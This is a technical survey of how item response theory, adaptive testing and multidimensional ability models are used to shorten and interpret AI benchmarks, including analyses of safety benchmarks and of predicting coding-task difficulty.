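Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, object that tinyBenchmarks fitted up to 15 abilities per system to data from only 395 systems. They used results from more than 5,000 systems and estimated a single ability per benchmark for each. From the 28,632 questions in six benchmarks, they first dropped those that nearly every system passed or that had no relation to the total score. They then cut each benchmark to 350 questions by trying thousands of random subsets. Finally, they fitted item response models and kept the questions with the most information at different levels of ability. This left 858 questions, just under 3% of the original set. The typical error (root mean square) was 1.24 points for a single benchmark and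 0.58 for the average of all six.

Kipnis and colleagues measured these errors on systems they had set aside at random from the same leaderboard. Many entries on such leaderboards are variants of the same few open models, so the test gives little evidence about how large the errors would be for a new generation of systems.

It's also unclear how much of the saving is due to item response theory. Before fitting any such model, Kipnis and colleagues took random subsets of 200 questions or fewer and used a curve to convert the subset score into the full score. The errors were usually below 3 points. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predict the total score without estimating abilities. They select questions whose results are strongly related to the total but only weakly related to one another, then use regression to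 predict the total from single answers and pairs of answers. With 30 earlier systems and 5% of the questions, this predicted scores and rankings better than the item response methods. An evaluator who wants only the percentage on the full benchmark may therefore not need an ability scale, which is more useful when different systems take different questions.

### An adaptive test, step by step

A fixed short test must include easy questions for weak systems and hard ones for strong systems, so every system answers some questions that provide little information about its ability. An adaptive test selects each question based on the system's earlier results, as some computerized exams for people do.

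Suppose the evaluator has many tasks at every half unit of difficulty, all with a slope of 1.5. The evaluator gives the system's ability a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which keeps the estimate finite after a single pass. The first task has a difficulty of 0 because such a task gives the most information about a system of ability 0. After each result, the evaluator updates the ability estimate and picks the unused task that gives the most information at the new estimate.

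| Task | Difficulty | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Pass | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | Fail | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Fail | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The test stops when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out. Each further task adds about 0.56 to the total information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 15 more tasks. The system will pass roughly half of them however able it is, because the tasks get harder as its estimated ability rises. The percentage passed in an adaptive test therefore doesn't measure ability, and comparisons between systems depend entirely on the fitted difficulties and slopes.

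An evaluator who wants to rank several systems can stop testing those whose position is already clear. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), which extends adaptive testing to graded scores, reports that this rule used 32% fewer questions than a fixed-length adaptive test. Ling and colleagues point out that telling apart two systems of nearly equal ability may still take almost the whole benchmark. Adaptive tests also take longer to run, because the evaluator needs each result before choosing the next question, while an ordinary benchmark can run all its questions at once.

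### Fluid Benchmarking

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of adaptive and fixed tests. The researchers fitted a two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. They then tested six other language models at 61 to 94 points each during training, when developers need frequent measurements that take little compute.

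Hofmann and colleagues assessed how well a short test predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same capability, and how much a model's measured progress fluctuated. A fluctuation of 10 means the score's total movement up and down was about ten times its net change. They also estimated abilities from random questions, to separate the effect of the item response model from that of choosing questions adaptively.

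| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, Fluid loses most of its advantage in predicting ranks but keeps its advantage in fluctuation. The remaining advantage comes from choosing questions adaptively, since random questions with fitted abilities did slightly worse than plain percentages. tinyBenchmarks also fluctuated more than a random sample of the same size (30.5 against 19.8 with 100 questions). Lovish Madaan and colleagues reported this problem in 2024 and concluded that item response theory was a "false promise" for testing language models. The Fluid results suggest that the problem came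 from using fixed question sets.

On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Hofmann and colleagues stopped the adaptive test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighboring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 questions early in one model's training and more than 80 midway through. The adaptive test also avoided mislabeled questions without anyone having to find them, because such questions tend to have low slopes and so provide little information. An adaptive test of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 mislabeled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random sample.

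All six test models are weak by current standards, and their abilities were within or near the range of the 102 models used in the fit. The experiment is good evidence that adaptive testing works for models in or near that range, but it doesn't establish that the method would work on a system stronger than any in the fit.

Choosing informative questions does nothing about their wording. To deal with that, Jo and Wilson add their phrasing effect to the Rasch model:

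P(pass) = logistic(ability − difficulty) + effect of the phrasing

Their adaptive test tries to estimate a system's ability after averaging this effect over all natural ways of asking a question. They present it as a method that needs far fewer evaluations than the clustered bootstrap but requires stronger assumptions. The number of rephrased versions needed per question is proportional to the variance of the phrasing effect, so systems less sensitive to phrasing need fewer. If a benchmark's style raises a system's success probability from 50% to 60% on tasks of slope 1.5, the system's estimated ability is 0.27 too high, which is nearly as large as the standard error of 0.3 in the worked example.

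### Many questions and few systems

All these methods need good estimates of each question's difficulty and slope, and the quality of those estimates depends on how many systems have answered the question. metabench used results from thousands of systems, but recent benchmarks, especially long and expensive ones, often have results from only one or two dozen.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PSN-IRT, which uses two small neural networks, one for the systems and one for the questions, to estimate a model with four parameters per question. The data covered 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks but only 12 systems, eight strong and four weak, so each question had at most 12 results from which to estimate its four parameters.

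PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80.0% of results left out of the fit, compared with 71% to 72% for four older ways of fitting the same model. Most of that gain seems to come from the neural networks, because another neural method that estimates only a difficulty for each question reached 79.7%. Zhou and colleagues also split the test results into halves and ranked the systems on each. PSN-IRT gave the same ranking both times (a rank correlation of 1), while three of the older methods had a correlation of 0.97. With 12 systems, 0.97 means that one pair changed places.

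The question parameters were checked by refitting the model to random subsets of the questions, which gave estimates that correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. Every refit used data from the same 12 systems, so the check doesn't show whether another 12 would have given similar parameters.

Their conclusion about saturation is easier to accept, since it requires only rough estimates of difficulty. Even some of the harder benchmarks had questions with a difficulty of about 1 when the best systems had abilities above 3. At a slope of 1.5, those questions are in the 0.10 column of the table above.

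In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of fitting item response models: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and the neural method behind PSN-IRT. They took question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under three item response models across 18,000 conditions, and checked how well each method recovered the values they had put in.

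The first two methods, usually called classical, can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scale can give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there are few systems or when the systems' abilities don't follow a bell curve. Abilities on AI leaderboards are often skewed or clustered, so these methods are least reliable on the kind of data evaluators commonly have. A successful run of the software is not evidence that the question parameters are right.

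A question's difficulty is hard to estimate when the systems' abilities form clusters far above and below it. Take a Rasch model and suppose the abilities are known exactly. If 12 systems all have abilities equal to the question's difficulty, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is 0.58. With 200 such systems it is 0.14. But if six of the 12 are 2.5 units above the difficulty and six are 2.5 units below, the standard error rises to 1.09. The strong group nearly always passes and the weak group nearly always fails, which is compatible with a difficulty almost anywhere in between. The slope is even harder to estimate, because any steep curve through the gap fits about equally well.

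The number of systems needed depends on the statistical model and on how the systems' abilities are spread. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a traditional recommendation of at least 200 test-takers for a two-parameter model. Its two-parameter fit to 15 systems never converged and produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1, although the ranking stayed almost the same. A Rasch model fitted to the same results did not have these problems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) finds that 12 systems are enough for stable difficulty estimates. Those 12 were chosen at regular intervals along a capability ranking, with extra ones at both ends, so they avoid the gap in the example. A small, well-spread panel may well be enough to estimate difficulties, but the case for using one to estimate slopes is much weaker.

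Errors in the slopes are especially harmful in adaptive tests. The rule selects questions with the highest estimated information, so it tends to choose those whose slopes were overestimated by chance. If the estimated slope is twice the true one, a question whose difficulty matches the model's ability appears to give four times as much information as it does. In a test made of such questions, the calculated standard error would be half the true one. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) addresses this by accounting for uncertainty in the question parameters when choosing questions.

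### Answer probabilities in place of passes and fails

Running the same system again cannot make up for a shortage of systems, because it gives no evidence about how others would do. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, propose getting more from each system instead. On a multiple-choice question, many language models can report the probability they assign to each option. If a model assigns 70% to the correct one, the evaluator can record 0.7 instead of a pass. The log-likelihood then has the term

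q × log P + (1 − q) × log(1 − P)

where q is the recorded probability. METR's fit has the same form, with the share of attempts passed in the place of q. For an ordinary pass or fail, q is 1 or 0, so both kinds of system can go into one fit.

Takayama and Shimizu ran simulations with 100 questions. When they started with 100 systems that had only pass-or-fail results, adding 50 systems with probabilities improved the estimates of the question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with pass-or-fail results. When they started with 100 systems that had probabilities, adding a few with pass-or-fail results at first increased the error, because the method gives these noisier results the same weight as the probabilities.

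The size of the gain depends on how noisy the reported probabilities are, and the simulation assumed a noise level. It also assumed that a probability and a pass have the same expected value. Real data can violate this badly, for the same reason that lowering the temperature can change a score. For example, a language model that puts 60% on the correct option of every question scores 100% if it always answers with its top choice.

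Takayama and Shimizu ran into this problem with MMLU. They combined probabilities for 6,487 systems on one leaderboard with pass-or-fail results for 79 systems on another. For the 22 systems on both leaderboards, the pass-or-fail results tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities did. Much of the difference disappeared when they replaced each set of probabilities with the most probable choice.

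The method is also hardest to use on the strongest systems. Some developers don't release answer probabilities, and a system that reasons at length before answering has no single probability for its answer. Tasks such as fixing software have no list of options.

### When a new system has different strengths

A short test scores a new system using question difficulties estimated from other systems' results. Even if those estimates are perfect for the other systems, they may not hold for the new one.

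The simplest failure involves questions that no earlier system passed. As Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge, the fit cannot distinguish these questions and gives them all effectively the same maximum difficulty. Some may be far harder than others, but an adaptive test of a much stronger system soon reaches this group and then has no sound basis for selecting among them.

Slopes have a similar problem. In Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU fit, 121 of the 270 questions on high-school mathematics had a slope of zero, and their average slope across all 270 was 0.16, compared with 1.93 for high-school government and politics. The mathematics questions were mostly too hard for the systems on that leaderboard, so passes had little to do with ability. A short test built from this fit would leave out most of them, even though they might separate stronger systems well.

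The most serious failure occurs when a new system's pattern of strengths differs from that of older systems. Suppose a benchmark is half trivia and half algebra. For older systems, every trivia question had a difficulty of 0, every algebra question had a difficulty of 2, and all slopes were 1. A new system trained heavily on mathematics passes 60% of the trivia and 80% of the algebra, so its true score is 70%.

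An adaptive test that starts at ability 0 picks trivia questions. A 60% pass rate on them implies an ability of 0.4, where trivia questions are still the most informative. The test therefore never picks algebra questions, unless early luck pushes the estimate above 1. The statistical model predicts a 17% pass rate on algebra and 38% on the full benchmark. If the test starts at ability 2 instead, it picks algebra questions, estimates an ability of 3.4, and predicts 97% on trivia and 88% on the full benchmark. After 50 questions, both tests report a standard error of about 0.3. An evaluator couldn't detect the problem from either result alone, because each test included only one kind of question.

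Real benchmarks are more mixed than this, and a real test would usually detect some of the conflict. *CurveShift* (2026) describes a way to test for one form of this conflict, in which newer systems do better on hard tasks than their general ability predicts. The method estimates each system's ability without using the hard tasks, holds that estimate fixed, and measures how much the odds of passing the hard tasks exceed the prediction. Including the hard tasks in the estimate would raise it and hide part of the effect.

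Ling and colleagues report that methods based on past results may lose some of their advantage when new systems are much stronger than the old ones, and that random sampling can then do about as well. They find no compression ratio that is safe for every benchmark. They recommend checking short versions against newly released systems and replacing questions as they stop being useful.

An evaluator can also protect a single result by giving the system some randomly chosen questions and correcting the prediction:

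corrected score = average prediction over all questions + average of (result − prediction) over the random questions

In the trivia example, the first test predicts a score of 38%. On a random sample, the results would exceed the predictions by 32 points on average, almost entirely because of algebra, so the corrected score would be 70%. The corrected score is right on average however bad the predictions are, but bad predictions make it noisier. With 100 random questions, its standard error would be 5.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the plain percentage of passes on the same questions.

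## Models with several abilities instead of one

The adaptive tests of the algebra-trained system went wrong because the statistical model behind them gave each system only one ability. With one ability per system and positive slopes, the model ranks systems in the same order on every task, and the two systems below don't fit that pattern.

| System | Coding tasks | Mathematics tasks | All tasks |
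|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 60% |

With equal numbers of coding and mathematics tasks, the Rasch model gives both systems the same ability and predicts 60% in every cell. Its predicted totals are right, but its predictions for each type of task are off by 20 percentage points. The two-parameter model can reproduce the table only by giving one type of task, such as mathematics, a negative slope, so that greater ability predicts a lower score on it. If a third system scores 80% on both types, the two-parameter model can no longer reproduce the results.

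### Several abilities in one formula

Multidimensional item response theory gives each system several abilities. Each task has a loading for each ability, which is the weight that ability carries on that task:

P(pass) = logistic(sum of loading × ability − difficulty)

With a single ability, this is the two-parameter model, except that the difficulty here equals the two-parameter model's difficulty multiplied by the slope. Suppose coding tasks have loadings of 1 and 0, mathematics tasks have loadings of 0 and 1, and all difficulties are 0. The model reproduces the table exactly if system A has abilities of 1.39 and −0.41 and system B has the reverse. Some tasks, such as writing a numerical simulation, draw on both abilities. If such a task has loadings of 0.5 and 0.5, each system has a 62% chance of passing it.

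This formula is called compensatory because a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Some tasks may instead need every ability at once. A non-compensatory model multiplies separate probabilities:

P(pass) = logistic(ability 1 − difficulty 1) × logistic(ability 2 − difficulty 2)

If a system has abilities of 3 and −3, and a task has a difficulty of 0 for each ability, multiplying the two probabilities of success gives about a 5% chance of passing. The compensatory formula with loadings of 1 gives 50%, because the two abilities add up to 0.

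### The axes can be rotated

The same table has another description. Replace each system's coding and mathematics abilities with these two numbers:

general ability = (coding + mathematics)/√2

leaning toward coding = (coding − mathematics)/√2

Systems A and B now have the same general ability, 0.69, and leanings of 1.27 and −1.27. If coding tasks have loadings of 0.71 on both general ability and leaning, and mathematics tasks have loadings of 0.71 and −0.71, every predicted probability is the same as before. Geometrically, the two axes turn by 45 degrees while the systems stay where they are. No amount of data can show whether the systems "really" have a coding ability and a mathematics ability, or a general ability and a leaning.

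Researchers choose the axes by convention. Some fix certain loadings at zero, while others rotate the axes after fitting until each task loads mainly on one axis. For example, *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) fits five abilities to programs that detect AI-written text, then rotates the axes to make them easier to interpret. Researchers then name each axis after the tasks that load most heavily on it, so the name is an interpretation of those tasks. The non-compensatory formula doesn't allow rotation, because rotating the axes changes the product, but naming its axes still takes judgment.

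### Testing how many abilities there are

Rotation leaves the number of abilities unchanged, so data can help decide that number. Extra parameters always allow a closer fit, so researchers set some results aside and fit models with one, two, three or more abilities to the rest. They then compare how much probability each model gives to the results set aside. Adding an ability raises that probability if it captures a real pattern and tends to lower it if it captures noise.

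*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies this test to 134 systems' answers on eight safety benchmarks. The analysis sets aside a fifth of the systems at a time, estimates the loadings and difficulties from the others, and calculates the likelihood of the held-out systems' answers. The last column below gives the typical (geometric mean) probability of an observed answer, calculated by dividing the held-out log-likelihood by the number of answers (about 677,000) and exponentiating the result.

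| Abilities | Log-likelihood, data used in fit | Log-likelihood, held-out systems | Typical probability, held-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −266,294 | −281,521 | 66.0% |
| 2 | −248,299 | −266,803 | 67.4% |
| 3 | −237,002 | −260,009 | 68.1% |
| 4 | −229,606 | −257,724 | 68.4% |

Adding a second ability improves the held-out log-likelihood by 14,718, which is very strong evidence against a single ability, although the typical prediction gets only slightly better. The evidence for a third is weaker. The BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, is best with two abilities, while most of the other checks support three. The paper uses three abilities but firmly concludes only that there are at least two.

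The three abilities are refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward systems for refusing harmful requests, and abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively, at about −0.7, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A system that refuses more requests of every kind therefore scores higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on OR-Bench-Hard. These gains and losses partly cancel in a plain average of all eight scores, but more of the benchmarks reward refusal, so a developer can raise the average by making a system refuse indiscriminately. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01), so neither can be used to estimate the other. The names are based on which benchmarks grouped together, and nobody has yet validated them against other evidence.

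Held-out results can also show that a model is too flexible. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures on more than 4,000 systems from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. It scored each structure by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen held-out pass a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen held-out fail. A single ability scored 0.90. A general ability plus a separate, uncorrelated ability for each benchmark scored 0.95. Letting the benchmark abilities correlate gave the closest match to the correlations in the data but lowered the score to 0.77. Six unrelated benchmark abilities with no general ability also scored 0.95, so prediction alone did not show that there is a general ability. Of the two structures that scored 0.95, Hardy and colleagues preferred the one with a general ability because it also accounted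 for the correlations between benchmarks.

The result of such a test depends on what the researchers hold out. If they fit the statistical model to data from one variant of a base model and test it on another variant, a quirk of that model family can look like a real ability. Holding out whole families would be a stricter test.

### What BenchMIRT found inside benchmarks

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, fits a multidimensional model to the results of 100 open-weight systems on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2 uses six of the benchmarks to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety. It fitted the model without using these two categories, but the model's two main axes matched them, and the same two axes appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. The table gives the correlations between the systems' benchmark scores and their positions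 on each axis.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Reasoning axis | Safety axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The safety axis appears to be reversed, since systems that do well on HarmBench have low values on it. This does not affect the model's predictions, which stay the same when an ability and all its loadings change sign.

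BBQ tests whether systems rely on social stereotypes, but its questions also require keeping track of who did what, and its scores rise and fall almost entirely with reasoning ability. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and treats failure to supply it as the desired result, so weaker systems look safer. If a new system scores better on BBQ and worse on WMDP than its predecessor, it may simply be more capable.

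Some benchmarks also mix different kinds of questions. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts, 250 are harmless requests that test for excessive refusal. Results on those 250 are more closely related to reasoning than to safety. The same is true of HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, but not of the rest of that benchmark.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a system does equally well on every question in a benchmark. That method ignores differences in difficulty, so a model with one ability would probably beat it too, and the comparison doesn't show how much the second axis adds. Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking systems by their results on held-out questions. All 100 systems date from March 2025 or earlier. The axes also depend on the choice of benchmarks,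 because an axis can appear only if enough questions vary along it, and ten of these 16 benchmarks were about safety.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds the unusual pattern of strengths that the Claude models show in the data behind Epoch's index. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variance.

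The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to general capability. The second component had positive weights on benchmarks where systems operate computers or carry out long tasks, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five systems with the highest values on it were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

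Epoch checked whether the second component could be noise using parallel analysis, which compares it with the components of random data of the same shape, and the result was borderline. Epoch had also filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar systems, which may make the data look more orderly than they are. But the pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents, and the later split between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's separate indexes suggests that it has lasted.

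Principal component analysis makes the second component uncorrelated with general capability, so that component tends to look like a trade-off. If the components are rotated, the same data could instead show one agentic ability and one mathematical and visual ability, with developers improving both at different speeds. The negative weights are therefore not evidence that training Claude for agentic work made it worse at mathematics.

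### Two planning abilities

Even a narrow subject can involve more than one ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models from three families on 1,040 planning problems whose solutions a computer can check. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step, or worked in an agent program with scratch files.

A non-compensatory model with two abilities did best on criteria that balance fit against complexity. It raised the typical probability assigned to a held-out answer from 70% to 72%, and going to four abilities added less than half a percentage point. Huang and colleagues named the two abilities operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is possible and what it would change, and structural enumeration, which covers what can ever be reached from a starting point. Greater model size and step-by-step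 reasoning improved operational reasoning but hardly affected structural enumeration.

They conclude that strength in one ability can't fully offset weakness in the other, because a compensatory model with two abilities predicted little better than a model with one. However, their compensatory model has no loadings, so the two abilities enter every prediction only as a sum, which a single number could replace. The results support two abilities over one, but a fair test of whether the abilities compensate for each other would need a compensatory model with loadings.

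Huang and colleagues also tested what the axes mean by giving a model extra information. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable states, its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 57% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a misleading list lowered accuracy by 23 points. Across all the tasks, the complete list raised the estimated structural ability and left the operational one unchanged. This is better evidence for an axis's name than a pattern of loadings, because a specific change had the effect one would expect from the name. However, the list did not help on questions about landmarks, which are things that must happen in every successful plan (54% without the list, 52% with it). These questions load on the same axis as the reachability questions, so "structural enumeration" may cover several skills.

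The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, and none were proprietary, so the lack of progress on structural enumeration may not hold for the leading systems.

### Four axes for people and AI systems

The group that had placed human reference levels on Epoch's scale also built a model with four abilities. It uses the compensatory formula, treats whole benchmarks as tasks, and sets a fixed floor for guessing. It allows only positive loadings, which limits how far the axes can rotate.

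The group had only 6% of the possible scores, or about six per test-taker, to estimate four abilities. Separate runs of the fit converged to two different sets of axes. The group then added the assumptions that its ordering of the human levels holds on every axis and that successive releases in a model family tend to improve. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI systems compared with people, summer 2026 |
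|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, as only older systems took the main tests |

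Four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, mainly on the agentic axis, which had few human measurements. In those runs, the best systems were still below average people in fluid intelligence. The comparison with people is therefore less certain than the axes, which also depend on the added assumptions.

The four-axis model predicted scores left out of the fit better than the single-ability model did, by about 1,000 units of log-likelihood (standard error 33), and better than a three-axis version by 191. The test included the human results and the puzzles that are easy for people, which the single-ability model predicts worst, so the four-axis model's advantage would probably be smaller for AI systems alone.

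### When one ability is enough

AI systems that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and the correlation is nearly as high between categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 systems' scores on ten benchmarks, and parallel analysis supports keeping only that factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds that a single factor fits well, and separate factors would probably have been almost perfectly correlated. The single factor did not account for every link between benchmarks. For example, MMLU remained linked to the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, probably because MMLU includes mathematics and science questions.

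Fitting extra abilities also takes more data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* fitted a model with two abilities to each of 15 small benchmarks, and in 14 cases the simulation did not settle on stable estimates. Rotation may explain part of this, since runs can place the axes differently and still make the same predictions. But an evaluator who needs stable task difficulties can't use such a fit.

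For a rough ranking of general-purpose AI systems, one ability therefore loses little and is easier to estimate. It is a poor choice for comparing people with AI systems, for safety scores that pull in opposite directions, or for picking a system for a particular kind of work. A useful compromise is the structure favored by Hardy and colleagues:

P(pass) = logistic(general loading × general ability + specific loading × benchmark ability − difficulty)

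This keeps one main number but doesn't assume that it accounts for everything. Hardy and colleagues also adjusted for model size, tuning and who submitted each system. Their ranking by general ability had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the original leaderboard, but only one of the systems in the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1%. The choice of structure can therefore matter most among the top systems, which developers and buyers watch most closely.

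### A dominant factor without a single mechanism

A strong first factor means that AI systems' scores tend to rise and fall together. This can happen for several reasons, so it does not establish that one underlying capacity drives all the results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates this causal claim from the statistical one, drawing on a century of argument over general intelligence in people.

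Benchmark scores can correlate because separate skills improve over the same period. Suppose ten benchmarks each measure a separate skill, and developers improve every skill by one unit a year through unrelated work. Systems released at the same time differ randomly and independently on each skill, with a standard deviation of half a unit. Across systems released evenly over six years, any two skills would correlate at 0.92, and the first principal component would account for 93% of the variance. Among systems released at the same time, the correlation would be zero. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering long periods show higher correlations for this reason.

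Overlap between tests has a similar effect, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. If there are 100 independent small skills and each benchmark draws on a random 60 of them, two benchmarks share about 36. Their scores then correlate at 0.6, and the first component of ten such benchmarks accounts for about 64% of the variance. Shared training data could also make systems' scores correlate without any common reasoning mechanism.

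Model size is another possible cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 19 sets of reasoning tasks and found a factor that explained 72% of the shared variance and rose with the number of parameters. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between the tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained only part of the agreement. Whether one factor dominated also depended on the scale of the scores. When Kearns converted them with an inverse logistic function, two factors explained similar shares of the variance (41% and 37%), even before adjusting for model size.

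The share of variance that the first factor explains may also change over time. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it was 92% among systems from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialize in reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that the later figure comes from only four systems, which is too few to establish a change.

Epoch contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one ability drives everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers have to work on each improvement separately. Past benchmark scores look much the same either way. But if a developer stops working on a skill, that skill should keep improving along with the rest under the deep explanation and stall under the contingent one. Epoch suggests looking at results on an unusual task that no developer has trained for. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders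 don't know what is in the training data.

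## Predicting success on tasks no system has attempted

An item response model cannot predict how a system will do on a task that no system has attempted, because there are no results from which to fit the task's difficulty. The evaluator has to estimate the difficulty from features of the task that are visible beforehand, such as its wording, its tests or the knowledge it requires.

Predicting success on tasks no system has attempted is a harder test of a capability claim than fitting past results. An ordinary fit estimates each task's difficulty from the results themselves, so the model can match them even if no one knows what makes the tasks hard. But a claim such as "this system can fix bugs in Python projects" also covers bugs outside the benchmark, and predicting whether the system can fix those requires some idea of what makes a bug hard.

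Researchers usually score such predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the measure Hardy and colleagues used. It is the chance that a random pass had a higher predicted probability than a random fail. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.937 for a Rasch model of AI agents' results, but this was calculated on the same results used to fit the model, so it measures how well the model summarizes them.

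An AUC can also be high when the predictions use no information about the tasks, so it means little without a baseline. If one system passes 90% of tasks and another passes 10%, predicting each system's average for every task gives an AUC of 0.90. The same predictions give an AUC of 0.5 when it is calculated separately for each system.

### Estimating difficulty from a coding task's files

A single run of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, so benchmark designers would like to know how hard a task is before they run anything. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, try to predict this for four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a computer's command line) and GSO (making programs run faster). They first fit a Rasch model to published results. They then describe each task by a list of numbers, called features,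 and use ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps the weights small, to predict the fitted difficulties:

predicted difficulty = constant + sum of weight × feature

For a new task, they put the predicted difficulty into the Rasch formula along with the system's ability, which they know from other tasks.

Some of the features are ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 12 properties of each task, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how complex the solution is. GPT-5.4 explored the task's files and rated three more, including how many places in the code the fix is likely to change. The other features make up an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces internally when it reads the task and its reference solution.

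Ge and colleagues left out a fifth of each benchmark's tasks at a time and predicted the results on them. The baseline uses each system's average pass rate as its prediction for every task. The last column shows an ordinary Rasch model fitted with the left-out results included, which predicts about as well as any difficulty estimate could.

| Benchmark | Baseline AUC | Ratings from the description alone | All features | Fit that includes the results |
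|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The features close about half of the gap between the baseline and the best possible fit on SWE-bench Verified and about 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They don't capture the rest of the task difficulty reflected in the results.

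The "all features" column is relevant to a benchmark designer, who has the tests and the reference solution. A programmer deciding whether to give a bug to an AI system has no solution yet, so the description column better indicates how accurately that person could predict success. On GSO, ratings of the description predicted no better than the baseline, and most of the later improvement came from showing the rater the solution. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the description did nearly as well as all the features together, perhaps partly because the rater also saw the designers' label of easy, medium or hard.

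Seeing the tests helped a good deal on SWE-bench Verified, but this may be partly because it lets a rater spot flawed tasks like those in OpenAI's audit. Systems can fail such tasks for reasons that have little to do with their skill at fixing bugs.

### Separate abilities for the language model and the scaffold

Public leaderboards rarely test the same combination of language model and scaffold, but they often share one or the other. Ge and colleagues therefore give each part its own ability:

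P(pass) = logistic(language-model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)

If a language model has an ability of 1 and a task has a difficulty of 1, the success probability is 62% with a scaffold of ability 0.5 and 38% with a scaffold of ability −0.5. Models and scaffolds that appear on more than one leaderboard link the leaderboards, much as shared systems link the benchmarks in Epoch's index. The formula also predicts success rates for combinations nobody has tested.

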